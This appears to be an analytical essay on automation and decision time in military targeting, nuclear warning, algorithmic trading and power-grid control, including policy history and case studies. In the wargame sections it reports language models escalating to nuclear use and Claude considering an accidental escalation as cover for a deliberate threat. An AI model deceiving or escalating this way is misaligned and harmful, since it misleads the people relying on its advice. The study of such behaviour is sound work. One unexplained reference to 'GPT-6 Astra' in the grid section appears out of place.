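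Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in 2025, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning. A solid-fuelled missile burns for about three minutes. If satellites take 45 seconds to detect it and work out its course, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it, 35 seconds remain for everything else. Nobody could brief a president in that time, so political leaders would have to set the conditions for firing in advance. AI might help to classify a launch, but designers have very few real attacks to train or test it on.

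NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of Pentagon doctrine. The revision suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx does both without AI, so the official's statement may be accurate and still leave out some of the department's most autonomous weapons.

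### What US policy allows

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. Such a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more operator input.

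Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit that description when they shoot at missiles. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which would include a drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked. If the same drone could choose another target after losing the first, it would need the review. A software update might add that ability without changing the drone's appearance.

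This policy is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The latest version known to be public dates from January 2023.

In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the deadline and warned that weaker reviews could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also said an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would close its bases to US forces. The Patriot's failures support his concern about friendly fire, since the Army had tested and used that system for two decades.

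Bondar and Mande would extend the directive's definition to software that can choose targets and order strikes without a person, because the drone that carries the explosive may make no choices itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter wording instead, since officials and critics already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Both ideas have merit, but wider coverage matters more, because a review of the drone alone could miss the program that picks its targets.

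Rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent them all. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

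### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already helping with targeting in Maven, refused to remove its contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response in February and March coercive and unprecedented. Anthropic sued after the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products and declared it a risk to the military supply chain, a label previously reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries.

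Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, and that the law and elected leaders, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. If a company could withdraw a model during a war, commanders might lose a tool when they most needed it. NSPM-11 later made this position official policy, directing agencies to ensure that no company can, without government approval, disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on.

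The Pentagon is right that a private contract is a poor place to decide how a country fights. But Amodei's claim about reliability is a factual one that the Pentagon could answer with test results. A promise to obey the law doesn't show that a model can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

The dispute had little to do with weapons that must fire within seconds. A large language model that needs more than two seconds to answer a multiple-choice question would use up much of the 7.5 seconds a ship has to respond, and existing rule-based software already does the job faster. Claude would be more useful in the software that assigns targets to many drones over minutes or hours. Over that time, a person can usually approve each target, so the case for removing human approval has to rest on the number of targets or the loss of radio links.

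### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They still have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

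At their review conference in November 2026, seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan outlet that relayed Reuters' reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text used "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". A group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

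Supporters of a treaty argue that a machine cannot make the judgments that the laws of war require, such as whether the military value of a strike justifies the likely harm to civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. This makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that rules will be harder to agree on once armies depend on the weapons. This last point seems strong, given how quickly drones have spread in Ukraine.

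Russia has long maintained that existing law, which applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. NSPM-11 presents military AI as a way to make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and accuses rivals of using autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. A government that believes this may fear that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. Inspectors would struggle to catch violations, because Patriot looks the same from outside in automatic and semi-automatic mode. Another worry, covered in the next section, is how opposing automated forces might behave towards each other.

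Compliance with any treaty on autonomous weapons would be difficult to inspect. That is a real weakness, but states banned blinding lasers in 1995 without a system of inspections. The need to stop missiles within seconds is a weaker objection to a treaty. The Red Cross proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Phalanx and other systems that shoot down incoming missiles could stay in service under such rules.

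Drones are harder to classify because one that loses its link and finishes an attack on a tank is aiming at a vehicle with people inside. A treaty would have to settle whether that counts as targeting people. Ukraine relies on such drones more than almost any other country and would probably want an exception for them. It was still among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's coverage.

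## Escalation between automated forces and nuclear decision time

Two automated systems can together produce an absurd result even if each follows a reasonable rule. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking $1.7 million and $2.2 million for a textbook about flies. One seller set its price each day at 0.9983 times its rival's, to undercut it slightly. The rival charged 1.2706 times the first seller's price, probably because it had no copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and ten days later the more expensive copy cost $23.7 million.

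Retaliation can work the same way. If one side answers each attack with *a* times its force, and the other answers with *b* times, each full round multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The fighting grows until some resource runs out if that product is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. If both sides reply with 20% more force each time, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the first attack. Governments have more than a week to notice this growth at one reply a day, but only ten minutes at one reply a minute.

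Military rules can have this effect without containing a multiplier. Suppose a navy orders its unmanned boats to follow any foreign warship at a distance of 400 metres. The foreign navy orders its ships to aim their fire-control radar, as a warning, at any unmanned boat within 500 metres. The first navy has also ordered its boats to shoot at any ship that aims such a radar at them. Each order makes sense to the officer who writes it, but together they could lead to gunfire within seconds of the first meeting.

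### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of this kind comes from the stock market. According to the official US report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the fund was selling them to protect shares it already owned. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

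On an ordinary day that rule keeps a large seller from disturbing the market. On 6 May, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. They traded the contracts back and forth instead. In the last 14 seconds before the exchange halted trading, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

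The fund's program responded to this extra volume by selling faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, which at 9% of market volume implies that the whole market was trading about 30,000 a minute. If trading had stayed at 10,000 a minute, the program would have sold only 900 a minute. Much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, although high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

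By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard, which acts when a chain of orders would move the price more than six index points, then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them, and an auction set the price at which trading restarted. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The pause broke the cycle without switching off the fund's program, which had helped to start it and which kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

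Individual shares had no such pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. The E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before, so there is no need to assume that their programs malfunctioned. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's sale contributed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who was active that day, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with large orders that he meant to cancel. The official report, written years before his plea, didn't mention him.

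### What a war lacks

The five-second pause worked because every E-mini order passed through one exchange, so nobody could keep trading while others waited. Opposing armed forces have no shared authority that can make both sides pause, and a commander who pauses alone may lose ships to an enemy who doesn't. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades that evening, but the loss of a ship can't be reversed.

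Other differences make war less dangerous than the analogy suggests. A contract can change hands thousands of times in a minute, but a destroyer that has fired its missiles has to return to port for more, and aircraft need hours to fly out and back. These delays give governments time to intervene. They offer less protection when forces are already close together, and the least in computer networks, where forces don't have to move to attack.

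Armed forces can also write rules that keep *a* × *b* below 1. A navy might order its unmanned boats to withdraw when damaged and let an admiral decide whether to respond. That costs little if the boats are cheap. But an enemy who learned of the order could sink one boat after another, so the navy would eventually have to respond or stop sending them.

### Wargames with people

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, ran a wargame of a conflict of this kind, described by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players played governments in a future East Asian crisis between China and the United States and its allies, in which all sides had widespread AI and autonomous weapons. They could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put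 its troops on alert.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that unmanned forces may deter less well than crewed ones, because attacking a crewed ship carries a greater risk of war. They warned that machines might miss signals of restraint that a person would understand. A single exploratory game can show how something could go wrong, but not how often it would. People also had to imagine how the machines would behave, so the game tested their expectations more than it tested any software.

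### Language models as national leaders

In later simulations by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same language model, chose over 14 turns from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated at times, even after the peaceful start, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the training to follow instructions and avoid harm, and no sensible military would use that version unmodified. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

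*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then privately and simultaneously chose actions, which didn't have to match their announcements. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

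At least one side used tactical (shorter-range or battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. No side chose any of the eight options for conceding something to the opponent. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne also added accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was accidental. If both sides take such an action on ten turns, the chance of at least one accident is 64% at the lowest rate (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) and 96% at the highest. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a less extreme action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

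Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. When the scenario set a final turn, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game and won six of eight. A buyer who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it safer than it was. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, whose stories may account for some of the change. The deadline also limited the number of turns rather than the time available to answer, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when machines act faster.

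The scoring explains some of the violence. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore win by using nuclear weapons, and conceding moved it closer to losing. The instructions also described one leader as dramatic and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that each model kept its own style when playing either country, which is a good reply to the idea that the instructions and scenarios decided everything. But the scoring was the same for both countries, so this doesn't answer the objection about scoring.

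Payne reports that an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and easily swayed by how the researchers described the crisis. Simulations like these can show a defence ministry that a model's advice may change with the wording of a question. They can't give the probability of nuclear war, because real leaders have advisers, fears and families, and don't score points for territory. As Payne writes, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A model that drafts the list of options could still affect what a leader chooses.

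### Minutes of warning

A nuclear missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust within about a minute, and officers then have to decide whether the signal is real, reach the president and explain the options. The procedures are secret, but public accounts allow rough estimates of how long each step takes.

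| Minutes after launch | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning officers report their assessment | 4 | 4 |
| Leader has heard the briefing | 8 | 8 |
| Last chance to order missiles out before impact | 25 | 7 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| **Time left to decide** | **17** | **None** |

The fourth row allows five minutes to send the order and launch. Leaders may want a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack, and ground radars can't detect a missile from Russia until it rises far enough above the horizon. If the radars detect it at minute 13, the leader has 12 minutes left. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

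Only a government that wants to launch its land-based missiles before they are destroyed faces this deadline. Submarines at sea would survive the attack and could fire their missiles hours later. A warhead from a nearby enemy submarine could still kill the leader before the briefing ended, so governments also plan for someone else to take over.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) found that in practically every nuclear-armed state only the head of state can order nuclear use. Reaching that person's advisers also takes time. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that, in exercises and in alerts over real missile launches by North Korea and others, key US advisers often didn't join the emergency call in time. Sometimes none of them did, which left the president alone with the general or admiral in charge of nuclear forces.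 A better way to reach advisers such as the defence secretary when they are away from work might have fixed this, but faster analysis wouldn't have.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data simulating an attack had got into the live computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected missiles, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes.

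On 3 June 1980, displays at several US command posts showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed from post to post. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Engineers later traced the fault to a computer chip that cost 46 cents. It had put the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because it came from the satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, saw a report of one launch from the United States and then of four more. He reported a false alarm to his superiors before ground radars could confirm or refute it. Petrov later said that he didn't trust the new system and that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Investigators concluded that the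 satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the report, so popular accounts that he prevented a nuclear war by himself may overstate his role.

A few minutes were enough in 1979 and 1980 because officers could compare the displays with other evidence. Good software could have made the same comparison almost at once. Petrov had no second sensor to consult in time, so he relied on his expectation of what an attack would look like. Software trained to recognise launches would have helped him only if its training had covered that kind of sunlight. Software programmed to expect a massive first strike might have rated the alarm as doubtful, but it would have rated a real attack by a few missiles the same way.

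Initial doubt was also statistically justified. Suppose serious false alarms happen once a year and real surprise attacks once in a thousand years. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Software that removed nine tenths of the false alarms would raise that to about one in a hundred, so a leader who believed every alarm would still nearly always be wrong. In a severe crisis, a real attack is more likely and the same alarm deserves more belief, but leaders also have the least time to examine it.

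### More time to think, or a shorter deadline

If software cut the officers' three-minute assessment in the table to almost nothing, the leader would have 20 minutes instead of 17 against a land-based missile, and two minutes instead of none against the submarine missile. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that AI can improve warning and speed up decisions, but warns that new weaknesses could lead to accidental escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that machines might be less prone to the emotions that distort human judgment. Payne, by contrast, sees value in emotion, because fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

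The minutes AI saves help only if the leader can use them to think. A government might instead use them to demand an earlier answer, or to justify plans that require a launch within two minutes. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a list of options written by an algorithm and trust it too much. Leaders already choose from prepared options, so the new danger is mainly that software will assemble options during the crisis that nobody has had time to examine.

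AI could also shorten the time for a nuclear decision by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers. A government that could no longer count on having missiles left after an attack would feel more pressure to launch on warning. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such searches. Even so, a government might become quicker to fire if it merely feared that its submarines could be found.

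A weak state has the strongest motive to delegate the decision, because it may expect to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in the first attack. Delegation can also make a threat more believable. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which people found automated nuclear threats more credible because humans had less room to back down. That reduced room to back down would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

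### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The system entered service in the mid-1980s. Its best-documented part is a set of command rockets that would fly over the country after an attack and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Most of what the public knows about the rest comes from former Soviet officers and designers. In David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), they describe a small crew in a deep bunker who could launch the command rockets if three conditions held: the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the bunker had lost contact with the high command. According to Hoffman, designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet leadership rejected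 it.

Rendall and colleagues call the Dead Hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. If Hoffman's sources are right, it automated most of the process but left the last step to people who might know only that the conditions had been met. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Its current design is not public, and there is no good evidence that it uses modern AI.

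Perimeter's automation was supposed to slow the decision to launch. Its supporters made the serious argument that a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his own death can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But a nuclear accident and a communications failure during a crisis could satisfy two of the three conditions at once. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter anyone who didn't know about it.

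### Promises to keep a person in charge

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control. The table uses the wording in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | May 2026 |
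| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | 2026 |
| China | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility", with weapons under human control | November 2025 |
| Britain | Human political control "at all times", regardless of AI use | June 2022 |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions | August 2022, noted again in 2026 |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | February 2026 |
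| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges others to endorse it | Undated reply to a UN resolution |

The list doesn't include North Korea or Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That may mean standing orders for officers rather than a launch by computer.

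The American promise covers both the information that reaches the president and the launch, while India's covers only the decision. Russia objects to writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it. SIPRI finds that governments generally are unclear about what the term means. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice or enforcing it.

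Outsiders can check very little of this because they can't inspect launch software or secret orders, and a government could change either during a crisis. They can read published laws, such as the US defence act for 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. But a state could show inspectors a human operator and still give that operator only 30 seconds to question a warning.

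The commitments are still worth having because they give officers a rule to cite against a dangerous proposal and make it embarrassing for a government to announce an automatic system. That may be enough in peacetime for weapons that governments already keep under tight control for their own reasons.

### Hotlines and agreed pauses

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to deliver. A direct line lets one side tell the other that a shot was an accident, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary.

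The other side also has to believe the message. In one of Payne's games, Claude noted that its opponent didn't know an escalation had been accidental, and considered using that as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A government might therefore have to back up its explanation by giving something up or doing something visible, such as recalling the ships involved or sharing part of their records.

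Rival states could agree on pauses in advance, although no authority can impose one on them the way a stock exchange can halt trading. For example, two navies could agree that if their unmanned vessels fired on each other, both would hold back all further automated attacks in the area for 30 minutes while their admirals talked. The trigger would have to be something both sides could detect. Ships would need to keep their defences against incoming missiles switched on, since a crew with seconds to respond can't wait for the admirals. One side could cheat by using the half hour to move forces into position, so the agreement would work best where neither side could gain much in that time.

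Kimball proposes a binding promise by the major nuclear powers to keep effective human control over nuclear use, together with technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. One simple firebreak could prevent a warning program from sending commands to a launch system. This is a sound design for any state, though its rivals would mostly have to trust that it was in place. Kimball also wants regular reports on how nuclear forces use AI, and independent audits. Nuclear powers are unlikely to open their command software to foreign auditors, but they could let their own legislatures appoint experts with security clearances to examine it.

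His most useful proposal is that states move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. A government that intends to ride out an attack and reply from submarines doesn't have to decide within 17 minutes, or within six. But it might lose its land-based missiles, and an enemy might be more tempted to strike them. This is a strong objection for a country whose submarines are few or easy to find. The United States usually has several missile submarines at sea, so it could give its president hours to find out whether an alarm was real.

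## Controlling the power grid

Grid operators can't put off a decision for hours the way a president with missile submarines at sea can, because a power grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, and generators have to supply nearly the exact amount that customers use at every moment. Engineers gave the quickest decisions to automatic devices long before anyone considered using AI, and left people the ones that allow some time for thought.

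| Time scale | Who or what acts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 17–40 ms to decide, about 50 ms more for a circuit breaker to open | Protective relays | Disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses its limit |
| Under 1 second to 30 seconds | Batteries, and the governors that control turbines | Stop a sudden fall or rise in frequency |
| A few seconds to 15 minutes | Central balancing software | Return frequency to normal and match generation to demand |
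| Minutes to hours | Control-room operators | Switch lines, change exports, order blackouts of small areas |
| Hours to days | Planners | Decide which power stations run and which lines close for repair |

The grid's fast devices work from local measurements and fixed settings. A relay in Seville can open a circuit before a control room in Madrid receives the reading that triggered it, because SCADA readings typically arrive every few seconds. People influence these devices mainly in advance, by choosing their settings and making sure enough generators and batteries are ready.

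### Why frequency falls when a power station fails

The large generators on a grid turn in step. In Europe, their speed makes the current alternate 50 times a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If one power station fails, the others briefly meet the same demand with energy from their spinning rotors. This slows the rotors, and the frequency falls.

The energy in a rotor depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. This is where the 2 comes from in the formula for how fast the frequency changes at first:

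d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2 · *H* · *S*)

- d*f*/d*t* is the rate of change of frequency, in Hz per second.
- *f*₀ is the normal frequency, 50 Hz in Europe.
- Δ*P* is generation minus demand, which is negative after a power station fails.
- *H* is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the machines' full rated power.
- *S* is the combined rating of the connected machines, in the same units as Δ*P*.

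Suppose a 30-gigawatt (GW) system with *H* = 4 seconds loses 3 GW. The frequency falls at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would take 1.6 seconds to fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz, the level at which European grids start to disconnect customers automatically. Batteries that replaced the whole 3 GW after half a second would stop the fall at about 49.7 Hz. Without them, the frequency would have fallen almost 2 Hz before GPT-6 Astra began to answer, even at its lowest setting.

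A bigger grid allows more time to respond. If the same 3 GW disappeared from a 300-GW system, the frequency would take 16 seconds to fall by 1 Hz, so a strong link to a neighbouring grid can help more than a faster controller. Replacing turbines with solar panels shortens this time, because panels have no rotors. If *H* dropped to 2 seconds in the original example, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in 0.8 seconds, half the original time.

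The formula treats the whole grid as having one frequency, and it leaves out voltage, which caused the collapse in Spain and Portugal.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. It was the first blackout on the European grid caused by excess voltage. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, which published the findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

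Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line does both. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much but produces about the same amount, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. For a given voltage difference, doubling the distance halves the reactive power that gets through, so a power station in northern Spain can do little about the voltage in Andalusia.

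Wind and solar power, mostly in the south-west, made up about 70% of Spain's generation just before the blackout. Only ten conventional power stations were controlling voltage, and few of them were in that region. That was fewer than usual because one plant had a fire and a replacement didn't connect in time.

Starting at 12:03 p.m., power and voltage oscillated 0.63 times a second for about five minutes. The investigators traced this to the electronic controls of a plant in southern Spain. A second oscillation began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes, with Iberian generators swinging against those of eastern Europe about once every five seconds. Grid operators had long known about this type. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had blamed both oscillations on possible faults inside a generating plant, but the later investigation supports this only for the first.

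Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed plan, reconnecting ten power lines and cutting Spain's exports to France. Because voltage had dipped, they also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E considers that the plan damped the oscillations. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, calls it relatively ineffective because it estimates there was almost no damping while the oscillations were under way. All three measures raised the voltage. The first two left less current on each line, and the third removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down.

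At 12:32, the oscillations had stopped and voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was below 420 kV, within its limits, but the grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, smaller ones lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
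| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic disconnection of customers starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, completing the separation |

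Most of the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power and putting current on the lines, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose at the remaining plants and more of those disconnected. The MIT Energy Initiative describes one large solar plant disconnecting 20 milliseconds after the previous event, about a tenth of the time a person needs to press a button.

Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of generation, and the automatic system worked as designed. But the disconnections also removed equipment that absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Bialek reports that blocking this response wouldn't have prevented the blackout. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, extra inertia wouldn't have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's either.

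### Would faster control have saved the Iberian grid?

The shunt reactors are the best case for faster control. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E. Staff had to decide on and carry out each connection by hand, so they couldn't add the rest in time. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly, which requires only a simple voltage threshold, not AI. The investigators' simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Reactors can supply part of that reserve, but they switch in fixed steps, while a generator or a modern inverter (the electronics that connect a solar plant to the grid) can follow the voltage smoothly.

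Spain already had inverters that could have helped control voltage, but its rules made wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When the plants cut their output in the first minute, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Portugal required renewable plants above 1 MW to help control voltage. Some of Spain's conventional power stations also failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and they faced no penalty.

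Relays at a number of plants were set to trip below the voltage that the plants were supposed to tolerate, and some tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The margin was already small, because Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A faster relay with the same wrong setting would have disconnected its plant sooner.

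Operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and 12:32 in which better information might have helped. A program could have simulated what would happen to the voltage if a few plants reduced their output. But unless its model included the wrongly set relays and the rooftop solar panels, it might well have predicted a safe result. Operators could see very little of the rooftop solar, so they would have needed better data before better software could help.

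Even the European scale for classifying incidents is suited to slower events. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to the final report extract in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), so it didn't count as a violation. The oscillations didn't count either.

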